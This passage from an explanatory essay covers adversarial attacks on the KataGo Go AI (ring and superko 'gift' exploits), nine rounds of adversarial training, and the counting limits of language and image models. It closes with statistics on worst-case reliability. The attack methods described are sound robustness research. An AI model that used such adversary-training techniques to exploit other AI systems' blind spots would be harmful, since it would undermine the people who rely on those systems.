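Wu wrote positions by hand, based on the original adversary's games, and KataGo at first started 0.08% of its self-play games from them, playing both sides to the end. As Go players online found other arrangements of rings, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The early results were good. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the original attack, Wu reported that after two months of dramatic changes in KataGo's predictions, each new network was still better than the last, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary, whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game.

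However, Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary further against the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues used the result as the starting point for attacks on two later networks. All of these attacks used rings.

| KataGo network | Time with ring positions in training | Further training of the adversary (days on a V100 chip) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
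|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each of the last three rows has a different adversary, so the rising percentages do not mean that KataGo was getting worse. The last adversary was better, and it also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained against that network. But a year of additional ring positions did not make KataGo safe.

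The attack on the December 2023 network was narrower than the original one. The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked. The attack failed in seven of the ten sample games at 65,536 visits on *Positional adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, and the adversary lost each of those seven by more than 180 points.

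Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten earlier versions by hand, failed more than 20 times before beating this network at 512 visits. He kept failing at the last step, when KataGo detected the danger. He finally won with a move that also threatened to capture a valuable group of stones at the edge of the ring, so it would have looked natural even if he had not been attacking the ring.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary in the last row of the table, which builds a larger, oblong ring. KataGo's training between December and May took about 8,000 days of computing on a V100, mostly on ordinary games. Training the new adversary took 293 such days on top of the training it inherited, and Tseng and colleagues stopped training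 it while its win rate was still rising. The new attack was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failures.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 KataGo network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues looked for new kinds of attack by training another adversary from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned to build rings. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 91% of its games against the KataGo network at 512 visits, though they estimate that the network is superhuman from 64 visits.

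The attack depends on a rule against repetition. Without one, two players could capture and recapture in the same place forever, so most rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. This rule is called positional superko.

The simplest form of the trap involves three points in a row between a group of the adversary's stones and the KataGo stones surrounding it.

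| Move | Left point | Middle point | Right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | empty | KataGo | empty |
| KataGo plays on the left | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary plays on the right and captures both stones | empty | empty | adversary |
| KataGo wants to recapture by playing in the middle | empty | KataGo | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, and nothing else on the board has changed, so superko forbids the recapture. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary fills the middle point, which turns the left point into an eye. If the group has a second eye, it is now safe, although KataGo had virtually captured it. KataGo could have prevented this by playing on the right at the start.

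KataGo's first move loses two stones and gains nothing. Even without superko, the recapture would only restore the starting position. KataGo's one way out after the capture is to make a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer. That exchange changes the board, so the recapture becomes legal. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few threats.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and repeatedly afterwards. At move 263 the adversary made an eye for a surrounded group at the top, so one more gift there would save the group. KataGo made that gift at move 344. It was still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

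Wu considers this a different kind of error from the ring. A reader of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its results, had suggested that the collapse might be too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Wu disagreed, because the sequence takes only two or three moves. The policy output favours the bad move and the value output does not reflect the loss, but a little more search can reach the capture and correct both. Consistent with this, the gift attack becomes less effective as KataGo's visits increase, while the ring attacks still win many games. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack at one visit but failed at 256 and 512.

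The causes also seem to differ. Large rings are rare in any form, but shapes like the one in the gift attack are fairly common in real games. They are almost always harmless, because the moves come in a different order and superko doesn't apply. When Wu changed the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions stayed the same. Wu's best guess is that the network learned the shape is safe and never learned the exception. KataGo's input also marks the moves that superko currently forbids, but it can mark the recapture only once the two stones are gone.

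Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so training on rings did not create this weakness. Training on the gift positions helped. After Wu added them in February 2024, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. However, the next adversary started from a ring attack, so its training was unlikely to find new versions of the gift.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

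KataGo's developers want the strongest possible ordinary play, so they give rings only a small share of the training. Tseng and colleagues put more weight on defence in a separate experiment. They started with the 2022 network that had lost to the original attack and improved the defender and the adversary in turn for nine rounds.

In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the defender's win rate levelled off, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. This method needs no hand-made positions because the adversary produces difficult ones during play.

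With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, though rarely all of them. It could also usually beat all the earlier adversaries, provided it searched at least a little. One likely reason is that its training data still included the games from every earlier round. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted instead that KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this while it learned about the next corner, and so on.

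The adversaries also kept finding new attacks. The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computation as training the defender, counting the computation used for the first eight adversaries in the defender's total.

That adversary had trained against every version of the defender in turn, but an outside attacker would probably have only the final version. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against that version alone. One started from the early version of the original adversary and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with 5% of the defender's computation. The other started from the finished original and won 91%, after training with 9%. At 4,096 visits, however, they won only 4% and 5%, respectively.

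The first of these two attacks exploits a normally good move that can fail on a ring. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner plays on the other and the stones stay connected. The adversary leads the defender to build a ring containing several such joints, surrounds it, and then plays into one of the joints. The defender connects as usual, which uses up a liberty the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The defender could have escaped by capturing some of the adversary's stones instead.

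The defence also weakened ordinary play. The original 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

### Learning the rule or collecting cases

One reading of these results is that KataGo's networks learn each variation of the ring separately and don't learn the general rule. All nine adversaries in the experiment used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and especially the group inside, which was small in some rounds and very large in others. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to people. A human player could capture the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties, and anyone who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

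Wu thinks there are far too many kinds of ring fight for KataGo to learn one by one. The table lists some of the features Wu mentions, with a rough count of the possibilities for each.

| Feature of the fight | Possibilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The ring's eye | none, small or large; an eye may also be of the two-headed-dragon type | 5 |
| The ring's connections | solid or loose | 2 |
| The group inside | dead, unsettled or alive | 3 |
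| What the ring must do | win a race against an outside group, make eyes, or both | 3 |
| Liberties that depend on a ko (a fight over repeated captures) | yes or no | 2 |
| Liberties that the opponent can fill only after a preparatory move | yes or no | 2 |
| Another ring inside the ring | yes or no | 2 |

If every combination were possible, this would give 720 kinds of fight, before counting the ring's size or each group's liberties. KataGo's training site recently recorded about 400,000 new training games in a week. If 0.3% of them start with rings, that is about 1,200 games, or fewer than two of each kind on average.

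Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly. Wu argues that what KataGo learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. Wu also gives little weight to which ring an adversary uses. Once an adversary finds one weakness, it has no reason to look for others, so fixing that weakness reveals little about how many remain.

The training method may add to the problem. In each of the nine rounds, the defender played all its new adversarial games against a single adversary. Learning to recognise the shape that adversary used most would reduce the error on those games about as well as learning the general rule. In the graph connectivity experiments, by contrast, Ye and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing all of the training graphs.

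The other reading is that the defences were working but needed more time. *Beyond the Board* reports that attacks on the defended programs took more computing than the attack on the original KataGo. Defending against a known attack also took little computing. Over the nine rounds, the defenders' training took 282 days on a V100, compared with 5,114 for the adversaries. The defenders' total was only about 1.3% of the computing used to train the original network. The experiment ended because the computing budget ran out, and no defender was trained against the ninth adversary.

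Some of the defenders also trained against weak opponents. The adversaries of the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds never learned to win often once the defender searched a little, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that training against them helps much. There are also hints of more general learning. The final defender usually beat the two newly trained adversaries at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against them. KataGo also learned to resist the rings that Wu added in 2024 faster than it had learned to resist the first ones.

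However, the evidence is mixed on whether defended networks take more training to attack. Counting the training they inherited, the successful ring attacks on defended networks took between 3,378 and 7,337 days, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. But an attacker does not have to repeat the inherited training. The further training needed against KataGo fell from 1,098 days for the December 2023 network to 293 for the May 2024 one. The gift attack took just 1,865 days in total, though it works only when KataGo's search is limited.

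Longer training might also have produced successful attacks. The two adversaries that failed at 4,096 visits had stopped improving, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred days of computing before it suddenly found the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the final defender is safe from these adversaries at high visit counts.

For the networks that researchers have tested, the first reading fits better. If a network had learned the general rule, a larger ring or a differently shaped inner group should not have made the attack work again. But the second reading may still be right about what longer training could achieve, since nobody has trained a strong Go program on a wide variety of rings at once, in a large share of its games. The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find that variety. Tseng and colleagues used 18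 times as much computing to find attacks as to defend against them, so they suggest developing ways to find attacks with less computing and training methods that learn more from each attack. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

No one seems to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 KataGo network against the ring or gift attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024 and was not KataGo's strongest at the time. A larger type of network had come out that month, but they would have had to change their software to test it.

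## Do the failures shrink in the largest models?

KataGo learned to handle the rings its developers added to its training, but attackers then found others. Language models allow a broader test because each generation has larger models and more training data of every kind. If scale removes blind spots, the newest models should count and follow links much better than those from a few years ago.

In the best-known failure of 2024, many models said that the letter r occurs twice in "strawberry" instead of three times. The main cause is that transformers read text as tokens, which are usually longer than a letter. The word might be split into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model can count the letters only if it has learned the spelling of each token.

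A model can get around this by first writing the word out letter by letter, because each letter is then a separate token. A right answer about "strawberry" now proves little, because many web pages discuss the question and a model may have memorised the answer. But models still make mistakes with letters in pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ask for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and models from several companies get it wrong.

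### Counting identical symbols

In May 2026, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* asked 126 language model versions to count the items in rows such as "a, a, a, a". The models could not use tools, and the task involved no spelling.

The test began with rows of around L = 32 items. At each level, Dai and Fan drew 16 lengths at random between 0.8 L and 1.2 L and calculated

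average error = (1/16) · Σ |answer − true count| / L

A model moved on to longer rows if its average error was below 5%. Once it failed, it was tested on lengths between the last level it passed and the first it failed, to narrow down its limit.

Every model had a counting limit far below the longest input it accepts. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exact answers up to their limit, then suddenly jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. If the models had been estimating all along, their errors should have grown gradually. Newer models often had higher limits, but versions that reason before answering did little better than ordinary ones. Dai and Fan concluded that language models count with a finite set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, rather than by applying a general rule.

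Because of the 5% allowance, these limits do not measure how far a model can count exactly. At L = 1,000, a model could miss all 16 counts by 40 and still pass. Yet a single answer that is off by 0.8 L fails the level even if the other 15 are exact, because 0.8/16 is already 5%.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), a later version of the study, uses a stricter rule and covers 205 models. Each model gets one row of every length, starting with a single item, and an answer is correct only if it is exact. A model's counting capacity is the length that best separates shorter rows, where most answers are right, from longer rows, where most are wrong, so an isolated error does not set the limit. The median capacity is 50 items, and the highest is 627.

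The collapse is just as sudden under this rule. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a capacity of 317. It was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 items and at most 20% of the time by 345. But the wrong answers are often closer to the correct count than the first version suggested. Of 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so the model had miscounted only the hundreds.

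The table gives the capacities of some models that can run with reasoning switched off or on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |
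| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Among models with a single setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 518, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-4o 50. Retesting the same model can change its result by 20 to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. The list does not include any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

### Newer and larger models

Newer models generally count further than older ones, but their counting has improved far less than their input limits have grown. The median capacity rose 1.6-fold, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those of 2026, while the median length of input that models accept grew about 80-fold. Dai and Fan write that the counting limit has barely moved across generations, but the 2023 figure rests on only four models. From 2024 to 2026 the median doubled, from 27 to 56, and the capacity needed to be in the top quarter rose from 36 to 115.

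Individual product lines do not follow this trend. Successive Claude Opus models counted to about 600 until version 4.6, but version 4.7 reached only about 157. Scores on a well-known test of abstract puzzles rose over the same releases. The price stayed the same, which makes a switch to a smaller model unlikely. A fixed limit of the transformer would hardly change from one version to the next, so the drop probably comes from training or a change in how the model processes its input.

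Size also helps, but not reliably. Among 103 models with published sizes, those with more weights tended to have higher capacities (rank correlation 0.69). But Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, lost count at just over 50 items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion, reached 101.

The choice of symbols can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs (§) separated them. A general method of counting would not depend on the separator. Even so, when Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 kinds of row, the ranking of the models stayed much the same, and differences between models explained about three quarters of the variation.

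Few people need to count hundreds of identical letters, so the result matters mainly if it predicts something else. Dai and Fan compared counting capacities with the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR, which measure how long a task a model can complete. The two were correlated across 24 models even after controlling for general ability (partial correlation 0.74). But between Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600, so better counting does not explain that improvement. In the later version of the study, Dai and Fan accordingly treat the link to long tasks as a hypothesis.

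### Why longer reasoning adds so little

Reasoning did not change the median capacity of the 77 models that Dai and Fan could test with and without it, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens when reasoning. It should have helped a great deal if blind spots disappear once models compute in steps. Seven models did gain more than half their capacity, but two lost more than a third.

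Dai and Fan think the reason is that a model cannot link a written number back to a particular item. The step-by-step method for parity described earlier depends on the model finding the next bit every time, but in a row of identical symbols, the items differ only in position. When a model writes "1 a, 2 a, 3 a", the numbers track how many items it has written, but it cannot easily detect when it has reached the end of the original row.

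The reasoning texts support this account. Dai and Fan classified 697 that led to wrong answers. In 125 of them the model stopped its list at a round total, and in 96 it continued past the true end. In 434, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Correct answers could be just as unconnected to the text, as when one model gave up its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. The visible text is not always a faithful record of the computation, so these figures describe what the models wrote but perhaps not how they reached their answers.

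If this explanation is right, reasoning should help when each step has a name. Dai and Fan tested this with object tracking. Four coloured objects start in four places, a series of instructions swaps them, and the model has to say where one ends up. Reasoning improved 12 of 13 models, and the typical model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps. In the same models, reasoning typically multiplied counting capacity by 1.07.

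### Following links in text

Another of these tests resembles a connectivity problem. The model receives a shuffled list of links of the form "river points to candle", follows them from a given word to the end of the chain, and reports the number that belongs to the last word. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only up to 89 identical items, followed chains of up to 299 links and was right 94% of the time within that range. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash had not reached a limit at 320 links, the longest chain in the test.

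A network that follows one link per layer would need about 300 layers for this, so a language model almost certainly uses its chain of thought or a form of the doubling method. The result is good evidence that current models can follow long paths in text when the points have distinct names. But this is an easy case of connectivity because each word has only one outgoing link. The model never has to choose between branches, keep track of the words it has visited, or show that no path exists.

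Dai and Fan also gave 29 models six tasks with rows and grids of digits. In one, the model removes isolated cells from a grid of rectangular regions and then counts the remaining cells with a given digit. This requires judging which neighbouring cells belong together. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded with up to 334 cells in about 72 regions, nearly as many items as it can count in a plain row.

Other strong models failed on very small cases. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed at least one of the six tasks at the lowest level, where the correct answer to most tasks is only four. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, typically got about three times as far as its counting capacity predicted. The wrong answers on small cases were usually within three of the correct answer. Dai and Fan suspect that these models misread an unfamiliar format and had enough capacity for the computation, but they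 have not tested this by changing the format. If they are right, this failure belongs with the shortcut explanations, at least for Claude Opus 4.8. That model scores higher than its counting capacity predicts on the abstract puzzles mentioned above, which also use grids, so it handles one grid format and fails on a similar one. The two GPT models score lower on those puzzles than their capacities predict, so their difficulty may extend to both formats.

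### What the network keeps and what it loses

The first version of the study also examined the internals of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The model counted correctly up to 26 items and made its first error at 27. As the lengths increased further, it soon began answering 60 for many different lengths, and later 100.

Dai and Fan looked for a direction in the network's activations along which values rise with the count, and found one in each of the four layers they examined. The values followed the true count closely up to 26 items. Beyond that point, both this pattern and the network's answers broke down.

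To find out where the network uses this information, researchers ran it on a prompt with ten items and replaced some of its internal values with those from a prompt of a different length. Replacing the values at the items changed the answer most around layer 31. Replacing only the values at the last position before the answer had an effect only in much later layers. The network therefore seems to build up the count across the items in its middle layers and pass it to the final position shortly before it answers.

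In 40 trials with rows that were too long, Dai and Fan moved the network's internal values along the direction that represents the count, to where the right count should lie. This did not reliably produce the right answer. The internal values contain the count, but the network must also use other information to produce its answer.

The later version of the study repeats this kind of analysis in six open models, with somewhat different results. Past the limit, the signal in the first layer examined still rose with the true count, although more slowly than below the limit. In the last layer examined, the signal fell as the count rose. Some information about the count therefore survives, but the later layers do not turn it into the right answer. Dai and Fan cite work by Datta and colleagues that found a similar pattern for letters in words.

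The proofs about counting help explain why long rows are hard, but they do not predict the limits. The embedding has more than enough room for a row of only items and commas. But an equal-weight average over such a row is nearly the same at any length, because items always make up about half of the tokens. The network has to get the count from position information or from something that occurs once, such as a start marker. The marker's share of the average is 1/101 for 50 items with their commas and 1/103 for 51, a difference of about 0.0002. The network would have to learn to read such values very precisely, and that precision rarely helps it predict ordinary text.

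### When a program does the counting

All these capacities apply to models without tools. A model that can run code should have no difficulty if the program receives the right row.

Dai and Fan tested that step separately by giving two models a tool and telling them to pass it an exact copy of the row. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied correctly up to 420 items and then left out 50 to 200 at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 copied correctly up to 448 items and then added up to 475 extra items. Copying the row to a tool more than quadrupled the length Claude Sonnet 5 could handle but did not remove the limit. If the program reads the original file instead, the model has nothing to copy and the limit disappears.

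This weakens the first version's conclusion that reliable rule-following will need changes to the architecture. A system that can store its input and run code on it already has a solution to the counting problem. The remaining risks, described earlier, are that the model never calls the program or gives it a faulty copy of the input.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Counting identical letters is an artificial task, and Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* covers a wider range. Kelly and colleagues released it on 24 November 2026 with 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four, each with one original and three variations that have different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First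 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

The researchers scored 18 models in two ways. The best five were right on 96 to 98% of single tries, but they scored 80.5 to 92.4% when every try in a family had to succeed. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

A small calculation shows how the two scores fit together. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that four tries in a row all succeed is

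0.98 · 0.98 · 0.98 · 0.98 ≈ 0.92

If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time has a 92% chance of being right on all four tries, and one that is right 96% of the time has an 85% chance. These figures are close to the reported ones, so an error rate of a few per cent is enough to explain a gap of this size. Over 16 tries, the chances would fall to 72% and 52%. If a model instead always failed the same 2% of families and no others, it would score 98% both on single tries and on getting every try right.

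The best five models also got every family right at least once in four tries, although they could still fail every time on a particular variation within a family. Most of their failures therefore look like occasional slips rather than blind spots, which would make a model fail the same prompt repeatedly. The difference matters mainly to someone who can ask several times and compare the answers, because taking the most common answer corrects only random errors.

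Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The scores therefore exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The selection also makes it harder to compare those five models with newer ones, because the questions were chosen partly for the five models' mistakes.

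Stronger models were much more consistent than weaker ones. The gap between the share of families a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. The models differed in age and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it fits the view that failures become rarer as models improve.

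For text, the evidence as a whole suggests that the failures do shrink. The best models rarely fail elementary questions, can follow links through hundreds of steps, and can leave exact counting to a program. However, improvement is uneven, and a new version can lose an ability its predecessor had, as happened with counting in Claude Opus. Every model whose limit Dai and Fan could determine also still miscounts long rows of identical items unless it has a tool.

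### Counting what is in a picture

Most of the remaining failures involve pictures. Across all 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. That share depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. But more reasoning time also helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols, which suggests that the difficulty arises before the reasoning starts.

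Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, measured this for counting. They showed nine models drawings of dots and two sets of photographs. For the drawings, they found the largest number of dots up to which each model gave the exact count at least 80% of the time. The table shows the results for five of the models answering directly.

| Model | Dots counted reliably | Exact on photographs of 2–10 objects | Exact on photographs of 8–80 objects |
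|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |

Some of the dot figures are rough because each number of dots appeared in only a few drawings. The plausible range for Grok 4.20 is 3 to 20, and it got more of the shared drawings right than GPT-5 mini did. The gap between the two Gemini models at the bottom of the table and the other models is too large for the small number of drawings to explain.

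The same Gemini models got only about half of the more crowded photographs right, although none contained more than 80 objects. These models can count 150 clean dots, so counting itself can't be the difficulty. In a photograph, objects overlap, vary in size and run off the edge, so the model first has to identify what qualifies as one object. People who label such photographs may also disagree about the right answer, which would make 100% accuracy an unrealistic target.

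Jia and colleagues gave the models an aid similar to the pointing children use when they learn to count larger sets. A model could place numbered marks on the picture, look at the result and correct it. In a fuller version, it could also zoom in, grey out objects it had counted and add a grid. The tools did not recognise objects, so the marks were accurate only if the model located the objects correctly.

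Marking the objects rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. On the drawings, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 72% to 62% and Grok 4.5 from 54% to 28%. Writing down intermediate steps is of little use if each step depends on a position that the model gets wrong. On drawings and fuller photographs together, Claude Sonnet 5 left 78% of objects without a correct mark, compared with about 15% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even when Claude Sonnet 5 did mark an object, the mark was typically off centre by 3.4% of the picture's shorter side, compared with 0.16% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

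Some models' counts also depended on the order in which they marked the objects. When Jia and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to start from the opposite corner, its count changed far more often than when they repeated the instruction. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, reversing the order made almost no difference. A correct counting procedure gives the same total in any order, so reversing the order is a useful test of whether a model has learned one.

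The study did not test line-following, as in Pathfinder or the spirals on the cover of *Perceptrons*, but the marking errors suggest that models would have difficulty there too. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture, an error of 3.4% is 34 pixels. If a model traced a line by writing down one position after another with errors of that size, it could easily jump to a neighbouring line 30 pixels away. A model with errors of under two pixels would be much more likely to stay on the right line.

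In vision, the best models have greatly reduced the problem but not solved it. Exact counts of up to 150 clean dots would be enough for many diagrams, but a user can't rely on a count from a crowded photograph. Results also vary so much between models that a finding about one is weak evidence about another. More accurate perception has reduced the errors more than additional reasoning has, so the third view explains less here than it does for text.

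### Thirteen eggs

Image generators have to produce a given number of objects rather than recognise it. In November 2026, a simple test of this spread widely online in China, with people asking image generators for a picture of 13 eggs. 李 (2026) reports in *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板*, for China National Radio, that generators typically drew 12, 15 or 16 eggs, merged neighbouring eggs, or ignored instructions about rows and columns. Only a few could reliably produce the right number.

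Wang Jinqiao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that common image generators get the number right in 30 to 50% of single attempts when a prompt asks for more than ten objects of the same kind. Stronger generators do slightly better. Wang attributes the figure to public tests in the industry, but the broadcaster's report does not name the tests or the generators, so the figure is only a rough guide.

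The report gives two explanations. In the first, Li Bohan, who teaches artificial intelligence at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, points out that most of these systems start from random noise and remove it from the whole picture over many rounds, rather than listing 13 eggs and drawing them one at a time. Each egg can look right while the total is wrong, because no step checks the total.

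The other explanation is that a generator tends to take a shortcut and draw a regular arrangement. Photographs of eggs often show boxes, which in China usually hold 12, 16 or 30, but 13 eggs do not fit into a neat rectangle because 13 is prime. Wang's advice fits this explanation. Users can ask for eggs scattered on a table instead of in a box, specify rows of five, five and three, or have the system draw 12 eggs and then add one.

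These tips improve the chances of success but don't guarantee it. The general figure of 30 to 50% also covers objects that don't come in boxes, so egg boxes can't be the whole explanation. A fair test would compare requests for 12, 13 and 14 eggs, both in boxes and scattered on a table. If only the boxed 13 and 14 fail, the shortcut is the main cause. If all three numbers fail on the table as well, the generator can't reliably control the total.

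Li Bohan suggests having a second system count the eggs in the finished picture and send it back for correction if the number is wrong. The results on dots suggest the best vision models could check a picture of well-separated eggs. They would be less reliable when eggs overlap or merge, which is also when the generator is most likely to have made a mistake. When the exact number matters more than realism, a language model can write a short drawing program that repeats a shape 13 times.

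Image generation therefore improves the least of the three. Wang reports that stronger generators are only slightly better at this task, and nothing in the report suggests that larger ones will solve it on their own. The most promising remedies add a separate counting step before or after generating the image.

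## How far to trust superhuman systems in rare situations

A system's worst-case performance matters more when the inputs it handles badly are common or when someone can deliberately produce them.

### The argument from Go

Before the attack on KataGo, researchers had trained attackers against simulated humanoids that had also learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues note that those humanoids performed below human level, so they might have been easy to beat because they weren't very good. KataGo was clearly strong, and the attack still worked. Gleave and colleagues conclude that worst-case performance lags behind average performance, and that we can't count on greater ability to close the gap.

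Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to close the gap between average and worst-case performance. Go programs play far better than people, whereas many other AI systems struggle to match human performance even on average. An attacker can only make legal moves. Because Go is a contest, learning to win also means learning to resist an opponent, while in some other tasks improving worst-case performance may reduce ordinary accuracy. The defenders even knew which attack to expect, and people can easily explain to a novice how to stop it. Newly trained attackers still beat all three defences the team tested. The team infers that the gap will probably be harder to close in open-ended tasks.

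In game theory, a player's exploitability is the gap between the result perfect play would guarantee against any opponent and the player's result against the opponent that does best against it. It is an exact measure of worst-case performance. Over equal numbers of games with each colour, a perfect Go player would win at least half. KataGo won about 3% against the cyclic attack at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least about 47 percentage points. An attack can give only a lower bound, because a better attack may exist.

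Self-play does not automatically make a network less exploitable, because neither copy of the network is likely to exploit a mistake that both make.

Finding the attacks took a lot of computation and required access to KataGo's network, so a company can make such attacks harder by limiting access to its system. But only the first attacker needs that computation and access, since people can then copy the method by hand. The attack also worked against other programs, including FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is not public. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker may therefore need access only to a similar system.

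Another reply is that large rings hardly ever arise naturally. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games, and Gleave and colleagues agree that they are rare in human play. This is a good answer for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but not for someone who plays for money against a stranger, because the stranger could create a ring deliberately.

People have blind spots too, so a rule against relying on anything with a blind spot would exclude every human expert. Tseng and colleagues therefore include a standard that counts only game-losing blunders a human would not make, and KataGo fails even that. Unlike KataGo, a person who loses to a trick tends to play differently next time. Pelrine beat the same bot in 14 of 15 games. Every copy of a network also has the same weakness, so one discovery affects all its users at once.

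### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a system fails on one kind of input, which makes up a share p of all cases. If the test cases are a random sample, the chance that n of them include no such input is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fatal kind of input occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test of 500 random cases has about a 61% chance of missing it.

The same formula gives the failure rate that a clean test can rule out. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

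(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Tests without a failure | Chance of missing an input that occurs once in 1,000 cases | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | above 3% |
| 500 | 61% | above 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 5% | above 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | above 0.03% |

If a system passes 500 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be just under 0.6%, which would mean almost 600 failures in 100,000 uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

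These figures are also valid only if someone recognises each failure. KataGo's users apparently missed its weakness for years, although at Wu's estimated rate some of their games probably contained large rings. Someone who consults a program because it is stronger than any person usually has no better answer to check it against.

An opponent undermines the calculation in a different way. A system's overall failure rate is

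failure rate = Σₖ q(k) · f(k)

where q(k) is the share of cases of kind k, and f(k) is how often the system fails on that kind. Testing on typical cases measures this sum for typical values of q, but an opponent can choose q. Take 97% as a rough failure rate for KataGo on rings, and suppose it never fails otherwise. If one game in 1,000 contains a ring, its overall failure rate is 0.097%. Against someone who builds a ring in every game, it is 97%. The network is the same in both cases, and a test that ruled out any rate above 0.1% would have been correct about ordinary games.

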